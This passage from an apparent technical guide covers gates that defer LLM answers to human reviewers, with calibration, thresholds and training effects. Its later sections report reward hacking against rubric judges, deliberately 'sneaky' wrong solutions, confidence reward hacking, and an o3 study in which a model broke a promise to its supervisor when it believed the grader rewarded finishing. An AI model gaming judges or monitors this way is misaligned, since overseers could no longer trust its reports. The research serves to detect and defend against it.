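- right answers that the rater rejected without it (FN)
- right answers that the rater accepted without it (TP).

For each group, *v* is the share of verdicts that are correct when the rater sees the explanation. The balanced score is the plain average of the four:

v_bal = (v_FP + v_TN + v_FN + v_TP) / 4

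Weighting the four groups equally keeps missed errors visible in the score even when most answers are right. A rater who accepts every answer scores only 0.5, because v is 1 for both groups of right answers and 0 for both groups of wrong ones.

Zhu and colleagues tested 19 university students on 40 answers to competition mathematics problems. Each student judged eight answers with an explanation and eight different ones without. They judged 83.6% correctly without an explanation and 80.9% with one. Each figure is based on only about 145 judgements, so the drop could easily be due to chance. A large benefit from the explanations is still unlikely, at least for students who could already judge most answers without them.

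The main tests used three small commercial models as raters. The table shows their results on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects. The last two columns give the share of wrong answers that the raters rejected after reading the explanation.

| Answering model | Accuracy | Balanced score | Errors missed without the explanation | Errors caught without the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
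| OLMo 2 7B | 56.3% | 0.654 | 47.9% | 84.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.4% | 0.629 | 32.9% | 65.7% |
| Tulu 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 0.648 | 32.0% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 71.2% | 0.639 | 42.6% | 56.8% |
| Grok 4 | 71.6% | 0.539 | 7.3% | 19.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.1% | 0.590 | 16.6% | 35.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83.3% | 0.563 | 5.2% | 27.5% |

The most accurate models tended to have the lowest balanced scores on all five sets of questions, with some exceptions, such as Llama 4 Maverick, which had the highest balanced score on MATH-500. After reading DeepSeek-V3's explanations on MMLU, the raters accepted almost three quarters of the errors they had caught without them. A gate that used these raters' verdicts as Q would release most of DeepSeek-V3's errors.

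The lower score may also have causes other than persuasive text. The raters could reason before giving a verdict when they saw only the answer, but not when they saw the explanation. A stronger model's remaining errors are also likely to be on harder questions. Both would lower the score even if the explanations were no more convincing. Whatever the cause, the results are another reason to retest the judge after upgrading the answering model.

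Zhu and colleagues also followed Tulu 3.1 8B through its training. Its accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose from 65.9% to 82.2% during preference training, which rewards responses that people or other models prefer. Of the wrong answers that raters had missed without the explanation, the share they caught with it fell from 71.7% to 60.2%, then rose to 65.6% in the final model. This share hardly changed on MMLU, so preference training does not always reduce it.

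Changing the style of the explanations did not reliably help. Rewriting them as numbered steps, in formal language, or more concisely lowered the balanced score for all three models tested on grade-school mathematics. Adding uncertain language to the least confident answers usually raised the score by less than 0.02, and making every answer sound uncertain often worked just as well.

Two repairs worked because they added information that the original explanation lacked. On mathematics problems, a model compared the response with other samples, then rewrote the explanation to point out the differences. This raised the balanced score by 0.024 to 0.083 across three models and two problem sets. It did not work consistently on factual questions, and it is unlikely to expose an error that appears in every sample.

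For factual questions, a model extracted the claims from the explanation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked each one, and the rewritten explanation included a note beside every claim that Sonnet judged false or could not verify. The gains ranged from 0.026 to 0.086. With Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, raters caught 51% of the errors they had missed without an explanation, up from 29% with the original explanations. A gate could also use the checker's verdicts directly and defer whenever the answer depends on a claim judged false.

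### Bringing in other evidence

The best way to find a false premise is to check it against something that does not depend on the model's beliefs. In the notice example, a program could extract the claim "the Act requires seven days' notice", retrieve the relevant section and compare the two. It could also rerun a calculation or check a claim about a customer against the customer's record. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) argues more generally that sampling, confidence figures and model judges measure the state of a model, not whether an answer is true.

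The check has to cover the claim that decides the answer. Perplexity's invented rule shows that a system can search for sources and still state something those sources do not support. A builder could ask the answering model to list the facts that, if false, would change its answer, then look up each one. This would also reveal some unstated assumptions, though the list may still be incomplete.

Where no reliable source exists, a judge with different knowledge can help. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. A probe on Llama's internal activity also separated Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors from its right answers better than a probe on Qwen's own activity (AUROC 0.874 versus 0.825).

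*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) uses a check that takes less compute. It runs the answer through a second model and measures how improbable the answer's words are under that model. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that disagreement between models remained higher for wrong answers than for right ones even among the 5% of cases where the first model's own answers varied least. A confidence gate has the least information for telling right answers from wrong ones in these cases.

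Different models can share false beliefs. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI choose the better of two responses. The three judges were 91% to 93% accurate on one benchmark, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. Two of them erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. If two judges are each wrong in 8% of cases and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in 0.64% of cases. At 7.7 times that rate, both would be wrong in about 4.9% of cases, so the second judge would miss roughly 60% of the first one's errors.

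Adding more judges does not solve this. Hossain and colleagues estimate how many independent judges a panel is equivalent to as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. Ten judges built from five small open models had a correlation of 0.206, so the panel was equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges.

A judge from another company may still miss a model's confident errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models make more similar errors when they come from the same developer, but also when they are accurate. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of strong judges from different companies were about as similar as those of three Gemini models. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models shared confident wrong answers on graduate-level science questions,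 although it compared them on only 46. Even a different type of judge can make the same errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised judging model.

In Hossain and colleagues' work, pairs of one strong and one small judge had an error correlation of only 0.07. However, the small judges were only about 66% accurate, so a gate that deferred whenever one of them rejected an answer would send many correct answers to people. A builder should choose the second judge by counting how many of the first judge's missed errors it catches and how many human reviews that requires.

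Using the answering model as the judge is particularly risky. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) had ten models check their own output and measured how often they agreed that it met the criterion they had used to write it. The models that agreed with themselves more often also reproduced more clinical mistakes that doctors had confirmed. This is only an association, but it is consistent with a model using the same wrong idea to write an answer and to approve it.

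Of these checks, only random audits of released answers do not require the builder to guess where the errors are. They catch few errors directly. In the invented example of 1,000 answers, 35 of the 700 with two high scores were wrong, so auditing 100 of those 700 at random would find about five. Audits are mainly useful for estimating how many errors the gate misses.

### Right answers with poor explanations

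A mismatch gate also produces false alarms when it defers right answers because their explanations are short, clumsy or too cautious. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.1 correctly chose looking into sunlight as a way to trigger a sneeze. It gave the same answer across samples, but phrases such as "I think" sharply lowered its confidence score under a method that measures verbal uncertainty. A judge that penalised the same phrases would lower Q for a reason unrelated to the answer.

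In one rewrite, Zhu and colleagues removed repetition and filler from explanations of grade-school mathematics, with instructions to keep every step. Among right answers that raters had rejected without an explanation, the share they accepted with one fell from 81% for the original explanations to 67% for the shortened ones with Llama 3.1 8B, and from 83% to 72% with Tulu 3.1 8B. The rewriting may have removed some useful content despite the instructions. Still, a builder who asks for brief explanations to save money could pay more for reviews.

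A strict judge can send reviewers many correct answers even when the explanations are normal. Tu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge Qwen3-8B's answers and reasoning on grade-school mathematics, where Qwen3-8B was right 94% of the time. In every 1,000 cases, the judge would reject about 316 answers, of which 278 were right and 38 were wrong. Deferring 316 answers at random would catch about 19 errors, half as many.

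We can use the cost rule to calculate when this is worthwhile. Suppose 1,000 answers have high confidence and 50 are wrong. A judge gives a low Q to half of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones, so the gate defers 25 wrong answers and 95 right ones. If a review costs £10, an error costs £40 and the reviewer is always right, the 120 reviews cost £1,200 and prevent £1,000 of losses. Halving the false-alarm rate to 5% would reduce the cost of the reviews to about £730, which is less than the losses they prevent.

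One way to reduce false alarms is to defer only for flaws that could change the answer. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used a panel of models to list the defects in reasoning traces and rate each one neutral, minor, major or fatal. The panel found at least one defect it rated minor or worse in 877 of 1,920 solutions to competition mathematics problems, so a gate that deferred all of these would send 46% of cases to people. Many of those reviews could be unnecessary, because Gai and colleagues found flaws behind many right answers. Deferring only for fatal defects could avoid some of these reviews.

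The severity labels need testing, because Wang and colleagues did not check them against human ratings. The builder could label a sample of past deferrals by the fault that triggered them, then count how often each fault came with a wrong answer. A missing step might be harmless in one task and a strong sign of error in another.

The gate could also prompt the model for a fuller explanation of the same answer before sending it to a person, and release the answer if the new explanation passes. This would release some right answers whose first explanations were too short, but it could also release wrong answers that the first check had stopped. In the cost example, suppose the retry releases 60 of the 95 right answers and 10 of the 25 wrong ones. It saves £700 in reviews and adds £400 in losses, so it is worthwhile. If each error cost £100 instead, the same retry would lose £300 overall.

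## What training does to the two signals

A builder who can train the model may try to make its confidence match the quality of its explanations. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses, a program scores each one, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. If the score includes a penalty for a mismatch between confidence and explanation quality, the model can avoid the penalty by reasoning better, by lowering its confidence, or by writing explanations that are rated higher without being better reasoned.

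In the invented example of 1,000 answers, 100 had high confidence and a weak explanation, and 40 of those were wrong. The table shows what happens if training removes all 100 mismatches in each of these ways. The assumptions are that better reasoning corrects all 40 errors, and that lowering confidence sets it to 0.30 for every answer with a weak explanation. Reviewers again check 200 answers.

| | Errors released, confidence gate | Errors released, gate with both scores |
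|---|---|---|
| Before training | 75 | 60 |
| Better reasoning | 35 | 35 |
| Lower confidence | 60 | 60 |
| Text that pleases the judge | 75 | 75 |

Training can improve the reasoning, which removes errors. It can lower confidence, so that a plain threshold catches errors that previously required a judge. Or it can produce explanations that the judge scores higher without correcting any answers, which leaves the 40 errors hidden among the answers with two high scores. The average mismatch falls by the same amount in all three cases, so it can't be used to tell which one happened.

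### Rewarding confidence that matches the explanation

Xiong and colleagues designed their rubric for this kind of training. Their method, CoRA, combines Q, the probability C of the chosen option, and A, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It first calculates an alignment score, limited to between 0 and 1:

T = 0.6Q + 0.4C − 0.6 max(C − Q, 0) − 0.4 max(Q − C, 0)

The first two terms favour strong explanations and high confidence. The other two penalise any difference between them, more heavily when confidence is too high. The reward is:

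R = A(1 + 0.2T) − 0.2(1 − A)C − 0.1 max(C − Q, 0)

A right answer earns 1 point, plus up to 0.2 for alignment, while a wrong answer loses up to 0.2 in proportion to its confidence. Either answer loses up to 0.1 if its confidence exceeds Q.

| Confidence | Q | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.935 | −0.265 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.190 | −0.190 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.040 | −0.040 |

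For a wrong answer, lowering the confidence raises the reward most, which is good for a gate. But making the explanation more convincing also raises the reward, from −0.265 to −0.190, although the answer is still wrong.

This incentive could be strongest on questions that the model always gets wrong. CoRA uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which here compares eight responses to the same question. The usual version, as Wang and colleagues describe it, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If all eight responses are wrong with 95% confidence, their rewards differ only because of Q, and the division magnifies those differences. Training then favours the wrong answer whose explanation the judge scores highest.

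### What CoRA changed

Xiong and colleagues trained Ministral 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B on math word problems (MathQA), medical exam questions (MedQA) and elementary science questions (OpenBookQA). They used 200 training questions and 500 test questions from each dataset. They used GPT-OSS 20B as the judge during training and added Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B as judges for the evaluation. For comparison, they also trained each model with a reward for correctness alone.

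CoRA reduced alignment error, the average absolute difference between C and Q, by up to 26.51%, according to the paper. That figure matches the result on MathQA with Llama as the judge, where the average error across the three models was 10.2 percentage points after correctness-only training and 7.5 after CoRA. On the same measure, the reduction was 26% with Qwen 3 32B as the judge and 20% with GPT-OSS 20B. The reduction was not largest with the judge used in training, as it should have been if the models had only learned that judge's quirks, so this is fairly good evidence of a broader change.

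Results on the medical questions were mixed. The table shows accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE), both in per cent.

| Model | Accuracy, untrained | Accuracy, correctness-only | Accuracy, CoRA | ECE, untrained | ECE, correctness-only | ECE, CoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 65.0 | 66.8 | 64.6 | 31.6 | 30.4 | 31.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 46.6 | 54.4 | 52.0 | 42.9 | 35.2 | 39.7 |
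| Gemma 2 9B | 51.8 | 54.6 | 55.6 | 46.9 | 43.3 | 42.2 |

For two of the three models, correctness-only training gave better calibration and, according to two of the three judges, a lower alignment error than CoRA. With 500 questions, accuracy differences of a couple of points could easily be due to chance.

Gemma had the largest drop in alignment error on these questions, and it is also the most worrying case for a gate. With Llama as the judge, the error fell from 18.3 points before training to 6.0 after. Average Q rose from 0.81 to 0.94, but accuracy rose by only 3.8 points. Confidence probably fell very little, because if the model was overconfident throughout, its accuracy and ECE imply an average confidence of about 99% before training and 98% after. The two scores therefore moved closer together mainly because the explanations scored higher.

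Even if every right answer had a Q of 1 after training, the wrong answers would have to average at least about 0.88, which is higher than the average for all answers before training. Unless wrong answers originally had higher-scoring explanations than right ones, training raised this judge's scores for the explanations of wrong answers. With confidence still near its maximum, a mismatch gate would be less likely to catch those errors. The other two judges also scored Gemma's explanations higher after training, but they used the same rubric, so they could miss the same flaws.

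Xiong and colleagues also used their surface-feature classifier to test whether training changes how well an explanation's text predicts errors. For Qwen2.5 on MathQA, the classifier's AUROC was 0.665 before training, 0.592 after correctness-only training and 0.741 after CoRA. This suggests that correctness-only training can remove clues to errors from an explanation and that CoRA can preserve or strengthen them. But the gain was much smaller for the other two models on MathQA, and after CoRA the AUROC was only 0.55 to 0.59 on medical questions and 0.50 to 0.63 on elementary science.

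The study did not use the mismatch to decide which answers to defer to a human, and it did not check its judges against human experts. It therefore does not show whether deferring on a mismatch would catch more errors after CoRA.

### Training the confidence figure directly

A builder can avoid the problem of pleasing a judge by rewarding confidence according to whether the answer is right. The method in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) adds a Brier penalty to the reward for correctness:

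R = A − (C − A)²

Here C is the model's stated confidence. If an answer has a 34% chance of being right, stating 34% gives an average reward of 0.12. A deliberately invalid answer with zero confidence gives no reward, so the model does better by trying to answer correctly.

If a logarithmic penalty replaces the Brier penalty, the honest attempt earns about −0.30, while the deliberately invalid answer still earns zero. In a small prediction task, a model trained with the logarithmic penalty gave an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time. Its calibration was almost perfect but its accuracy was zero, compared with 34.4% accuracy and an ECE of 0.02 under the Brier penalty. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) calls this kind of failure confidence reward hacking. CoRA avoids it because a right answer always earns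 at least 0.9 and a wrong one never earns more than zero.

The Brier penalty still treats each answer separately, although a gate depends on how answers rank against one another. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026) instead rewards coverage at a chosen error rate. Its method, CARE, pools answers to different questions, sorts them by stated confidence, and finds the threshold that releases the most answers without exceeding that rate. CARE rewards right answers above the threshold and wrong answers below it, and penalizes the others according to their distance from it.

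In the ten-case example, a permitted error rate of 12.5% gives a threshold of 0.70. The wrong answer in Case 3 has 95% confidence, which is 0.25 above the threshold, so it gets a penalty of 0.0625 if the method squares the distance. If no errors are permitted, the threshold is 0.97, and the same answer gets a tiny reward because its confidence is below the threshold. CARE trains with several permitted error rates at once. It also rewards the model for varying its confidence figures, which counters saturation.

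With Qwen2.5-7B trained on mathematics, coverage at a 5% error rate was 42.4%, compared with 0.8% for the Brier method, while accuracy was 73.1% with both. After training on HotpotQA, coverage on other kinds of question was 23.6%, compared with 12.3%. The Brier method's 0.8% partly reflects tied scores, because that model used only a few round numbers. If more than 5% of the answers at the highest value are wrong, no threshold can meet the target and coverage is zero. Coverage in mathematics fell to 16.3% without the coverage reward and to 20.1% without the reward for spreading confidence across the scale.

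The gains were less consistent for the smaller Gemma 4 E2B. In mathematics, its coverage rose from zero to only 0.7% at a 5% error rate, but from zero to 37.7% at a 10% error rate. These figures also use the threshold that works best on the test answers, whereas a deployed gate would have to estimate its threshold from past cases. The results are still strong evidence that training can make confidence much more useful for deferral without scoring explanations. A gate that defers on mismatches would then have to outperform the improved confidence signal alone.

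The model can also learn to abstain. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. Answering scores higher on average than abstaining when the chance of being right exceeds λ / (1 + λ). In the earlier cost example, releasing a right answer saves a £10 review, while releasing a wrong one costs £30 more than reviewing it, so λ is 3 and the threshold is again 75%.

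On hard mathematics problems, raising the penalty λ from 0 to 10 reduced wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% of all questions, with the model abstaining on 34.4%. Withholding that many answers at random would have left about 7.5% wrong. Describing the penalty in a prompt hardly affected 11 leading models of the time, which usually abstained on fewer than 1% of questions. Training a model to abstain builds the threshold into the model, so an organisation that wants a different balance between wrong answers and abstentions may need to train it again. If the model gives a confidence figure instead, the organisation can move the threshold without retraining.

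### Training explanations that a checker can verify

Another approach is to make bad explanations easier to detect. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model to write solutions to grade-school mathematics problems that a much smaller model could check. They call the large model the prover and the small one the verifier. Training alternates between two steps:

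1. The verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using problems with known answers.
2. The prover learns two roles. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for right solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns a reward for wrong solutions that do so.

In the next round, the verifier trains on the new solutions, including the sneaky ones, so it learns from the kind of error that is most important for a gate to catch. As the rounds went on, the prover needed more training to find convincing wrong solutions.

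The researchers then gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. When training rewarded only correctness, people became slower and less accurate at checking the solutions, and some later solutions were mostly unintelligible. Training with the verifier made the prover more accurate and kept its helpful solutions about as easy to check as at the start. People also became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky solutions, though this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

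Solutions from models trained with prover-verifier games were easier to check but less often right than those from models trained only for correctness. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) report accuracies of 60% and 80% respectively. To avoid this loss, they first train a solver for correctness, then train a separate translator to make its solutions easier to check. On their test, the solver scored 57.0%, the translated solutions 56.9% and an ordinary prover-verifier game 22.3%. They did not test the translations on people.

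A translator creates a risk for a gate, because the translator must keep the solver's answer even when it is wrong. In this test, 43% of the answers were wrong, so safety depends on the verifier rejecting them even when the translator defends them well. In their main results, Kim and Lee report accuracy and agreement with the solver, but not how many of the solver's errors the verifier catches.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes later work on self-proving models. After training, a fixed, hand-specified verifier questions such a model about each answer. Ideally, a gate would have a guarantee that no model can make the verifier accept a wrong answer, but such a verifier is far easier to specify for arithmetic than for medical advice. The paper also considers human reviewers who make mistakes, a case that proofs about perfect verifiers don't cover.

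### When the model learns to please its judge

The prover-verifier game retrains the verifier as the prover changes. In most rubric-based training, the judge stays the same, so the model can keep exploiting the judge's mistakes. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. In this account, reward hacking occurs when training increases the bias term while true quality stays the same or falls.

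*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured this with a panel of three stronger judges not used in training. At regular intervals, the panel reviewed the rubric criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. With GPT-4o mini as the training judge, the share that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With the stronger GPT-OSS 120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. In the most common failure, a criterion had two requirements and the judge gave credit for meeting just one.

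CoRA's judge, GPT-OSS 20B, agreed with the panel on about 90% of medical criteria for an untrained model's responses, compared with 83% for GPT-4o mini. This makes severe exploitation less likely in CoRA, but using a better judge does not correct flaws in the rubric. Even when the stronger judge was used in training, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's responses were more complete but less factually correct.

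Longer training can also turn a real improvement into exploitation of the judge. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tracked an 8-billion-parameter model using both its training judge and a stronger judge from another company. On medical questions, both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then fell, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. Dropping a random 30% to 50% of the criteria from the reward at each step reduced the decline but did not stop it. CoRA made only one pass over 200 questions, so its results provide little evidence about the effects of longer training against the same judge.

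A judge related to the training judge may miss some of the damage from training. In clinical consultations, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found that training raised the coverage score by five points but lowered appropriateness, which the reward did not include, by 28 points. A judge from the training judge's family measured a smaller loss. On nearly half of the physicians' criteria, it passed answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro marked as failing, up from about a quarter before training.

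These failures do not always occur. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports that gains from rubric training remained when two separate judges scored the answers without the rubric. The gains were small, however. For example, average answer quality rose from 0.743 to 0.755.

A model may also learn something more general than one judge's weaknesses. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from one reinforcement learning run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents stated that the grader, the automated process that scores responses, rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences.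 Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool during a coding task.

A late version of o3 broke its promise in 87% of runs when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and in 9% when they said it rewarded honesty. An early version did so in 40% and 24% of runs, respectively. The late version's behaviour therefore depended much more on what it had learned about the grader. Similar tests with harmless choices of coding style also showed a growing tendency to follow the grader over users or developers.

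This is strong evidence of the effect in that run, but it covers one family of models and mostly short coding tasks. Højmark and colleagues count a monitor in deployment as a grader, though they did not test a deferral gate. If the tendency carries over to such a gate, a model could write explanations that get past the gate's judge, whether or not they support the answer. Using the same judge in training would make this easier, because the model would already have been trained to satisfy it. A high Q could then reflect that training instead of good support for the answer.

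### Keeping the gate reliable after training

The builder should therefore not use the gate's judge to score training responses, filter training data or choose between versions of the model. Repeatedly rewording the answering prompt to raise the judge's scores is a milder form of the same mistake. The gate should use a judge from a different model family and, if possible, a different rubric. Builders who buy access to a model often cannot find out which judges its provider used in training, so they should test for the problem instead.

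A useful test is to run the old and new versions of the model on the same labelled cases and compare the share of wrong answers that get a high Q. If Q rises much more than accuracy, as it did for Gemma on medical questions, the builder should have a subject expert read some of the wrong answers with high scores. Detecting a rise in the share of wrong answers with a high Q from 30% to 50%, with 80% probability, takes about 95 wrong answers from each version.

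The builder should also recalibrate after every model update, even one the provider calls minor. Before the new version releases any answers on its own, the builder should measure confidence and Q again, recalculate the error rate for each combination of the two, and reset the thresholds. Rescoring a fixed set of old explanations at the same time will show whether the judge has changed too.

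## Setting the threshold and handing the case to a reviewer

The builder has to set a gate's thresholds using cases like the ones it will handle, because the error rate at a given confidence or explanation score changes with the task, the model and the judge. The builder also has to decide what the reviewer sees, since a badly presented case can mislead the reviewer.

### Choosing and testing the thresholds

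The procedure has six steps:

1. Draw a random sample of recent cases, and have experts answer each one without seeing the model's answer.
2. Run the model on the same cases, and record its confidence and Q for each.
3. Fix the number of reviews or the tolerated error rate before looking at the results.
4. Choose the thresholds on half of the cases.
5. Apply them unchanged to the other half, and count the errors that the gate catches and releases.
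6. Find the plain confidence threshold that defers the same number of cases in that half, and count its errors too.

The sample has to be random because records of past reviews cover only the cases that were sent to a person. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a system that receives the right answer only for cases a person has reviewed, as is usual for a deployed gate. In the invented example of 1,000 answers, the records of a low-confidence gate would cover only the 200 low-confidence answers, 39% of which were wrong. They would contain no mismatches, because every mismatch has high confidence.

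Testing on the second half helps show whether a threshold did well on the first half by chance. *Trusted Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a rule that picks the threshold with the greatest coverage among those whose observed selective risk is within a budget, such as 5%. This rule favours thresholds that happened to look good in the sample, so the true error rate will often be above 5%. The count from the second half does not have this bias, provided the builder looks at it only once. A builder who adjusts the thresholds after a poor result needs fresh cases for the next test.

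### How many cases to label

If a gate releases 300 test answers and none is wrong, the builder can be 95% confident that the error rate is no more than about 1%. If the true rate were 1%, all 300 answers would be correct only 4.9% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). If any answers are wrong, the builder needs more cases to support the same claim. The table lists how many released answers are needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is no higher than each target.

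| Errors found | Target 5% | Target 2% | Target 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 149 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 236 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 313 | 628 |
| 5 | 208 | 523 | 1,049 |

To pass such a test, a gate's observed error rate has to be well below its target. Two errors in 313 answers is an observed rate of 0.6%, but it only supports a claim that the true rate is at most 2%. The 313 answers include only those released in the test half of the data. If the gate releases 80% of cases, getting 313 released answers takes about 390 test cases, or 780 labelled cases in total.

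The mismatch group is harder to measure because it is small. If 10% of 500 cases are mismatches, the builder has 50. If 20 of those are wrong, the observed error rate is 40%, but the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so the true rate could be from 26% to 54%. After the split, each half has only 25 mismatches and the margin grows to 19 points.

Experts can label a larger share of the mismatches than of the other cases. The builder can compute confidence and Q for several thousand cases without experts, then have experts label 200 of the mismatches, which narrows the margin of error to about 7 points. To estimate the overall error rate from this sample, the builder has to weight each group's error rate by the group's share of all cases.

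Showing that Q improves on confidence takes the most data, about 2,300 cases in the invented example. An organisation with a few hundred labelled cases can set a confidence threshold reasonably well, but it usually can't show that a mismatch gate is better.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, used labelled questions to adjust the P(True) figures of a small open model, OLMo 3 7B, then released only answers with an adjusted figure above 75%. A right answer scored 1, a wrong one −3 and an abstention 0. The average score was −0.887 without adjustment and −0.042 with 100 labels, both worse than abstaining on everything. It rose to +0.023 with 200 labels, but only to +0.036 with 2,540.

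### Thresholds with a guarantee

*Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a score can rank errors well without indicating what error rate to expect. Risk-control methods address this by choosing a threshold based on an upper limit on the error rate instead of the observed rate.

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, describes one such procedure. The builder tries thresholds from the strictest to the loosest. At each one, the upper limit is

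observed error rate + √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

where *n* is the number of labelled cases that the threshold would release and *δ* is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. The builder stops at the first threshold where this limit exceeds the target, and keeps the last one that passed. Stopping there matters, because a builder who kept trying looser thresholds would have more chances of a lucky pass.

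With *δ* = 0.1 and 400 released cases, the margin is 6.1 percentage points, so a 10% target requires an observed error rate of 3.9% or less. With 2,000 released cases, the margin shrinks to 2.7 points, and an observed rate of 7.3% or less is enough. In both cases, the chosen threshold has at least a 90% chance of keeping the true selective risk at or below 10%.

When errors are rare, this formula requires more cases than necessary. For a target of 5%, it requires about 600 released cases even if none is wrong, while the exact calculation behind the table above requires 59. When every answer is either right or wrong, the builder can use the exact limit in the same search. Kotte also tested tighter limits on models of 3 to 72 billion parameters. Out of 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target, the basic formula gave an acceptable threshold for 51 at strict targets, and the best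 alternative gave one for 80.

Most of the failures had a simpler cause, which is that the models were wrong too often. Suppose a model is wrong on a share *μ* of all cases and the target is *α*. Even if every deferred answer is wrong, the gate has to defer at least

(*μ* − *α*) / (1 − *α*)

of the cases. In the invented example, 15.3% of the answers are wrong, so a target of 5% requires deferring at least 10.8% of them. A real gate also defers right answers and needs more. The gate with both scores reaches 5% only when it defers all 300 answers with at least one low score. The confidence gate can't reach it by deferring the low-confidence answers, because 9.4% of the high-confidence answers are wrong. If Q is informative, it can therefore make a strict target reachable, although at the price of more reviews.

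Builders should check what a guarantee covers. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration* distinguishes methods that control the error rate among released answers from methods that guarantee a set of several answers will include at least one acceptable one. The second guarantee is of little use to a gate that releases a single answer. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) describes COIN, which uses upper confidence limits to control the error rate among released answers, and LEC, a later, less conservative method.

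If the gate combines confidence and Q in a fitted formula, the builder has to fit the formula on cases not used to choose the threshold, because the guarantee assumes the score was fixed before the search for a threshold. Kotte combined several confidence scores, none of which came from reading an explanation. The combination ranked answers only slightly better than single scores did, and it did not make any more thresholds acceptable.

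All these guarantees assume that future cases come from the same source as the labelled ones. A new product, a new group of users or a model update can break this assumption. When Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and used them on another where the model was wrong more often than the target allowed, the error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 tests. Phillips and colleagues also tuned their thresholds on separate data but claimed no guarantee if the data changed.

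A guarantee covers the average error rate over released answers, not the rate for each kind of case. If 90% of the released answers have an error rate of 4% and the other 10% have one of 14%, the gate meets a 5% target overall but misses it badly on the smaller group. Where one group has much more at stake, the builder should set and test a separate threshold for that group.

### Keeping the rule outside the model

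A rule for when to call a person, based on how serious an error would be, works better in code than in a prompt. Letting the model decide would be simpler, but several other studies found that models do not act consistently on their own confidence.

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave ten models questions to answer or decline. A right answer earned 1 point, declining earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost a stated number of points, up to 100. A model should answer only if it is at least 91% confident when the penalty is 10 points, and at least 99% confident when it is 100. The models declined about equally often whatever the penalty, and telling them to use their confidence when deciding changed almost nothing.

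The experimenters then applied the correct threshold themselves, using each model's stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, this improved the average score of all ten models at penalties of 10 or more. On a scale adjusted for the penalty, Gemini 3 Flash went from −0.52 to −0.17 and GPT-5-nano from −0.69 to almost zero. But every score was still negative, so each model would have done better by declining every question. An external rule makes the decision follow the stated confidence, but it can't correct stated confidence that is much too high.

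Moon's main experiment shows that a prompt can make models abstain more often without making them adjust to the required probability of being right. The experiment used 12 versions of four small open models and stated the required probability in the prompt. Adding a line that restricted the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a required probability of 75%. Yet with that line in place, raising the requirement from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. With an external threshold on adjusted P(True), abstention did depend on the requirement, and the share of questions answered fell from 46% at a requirement of 50% to 4% at 90%.

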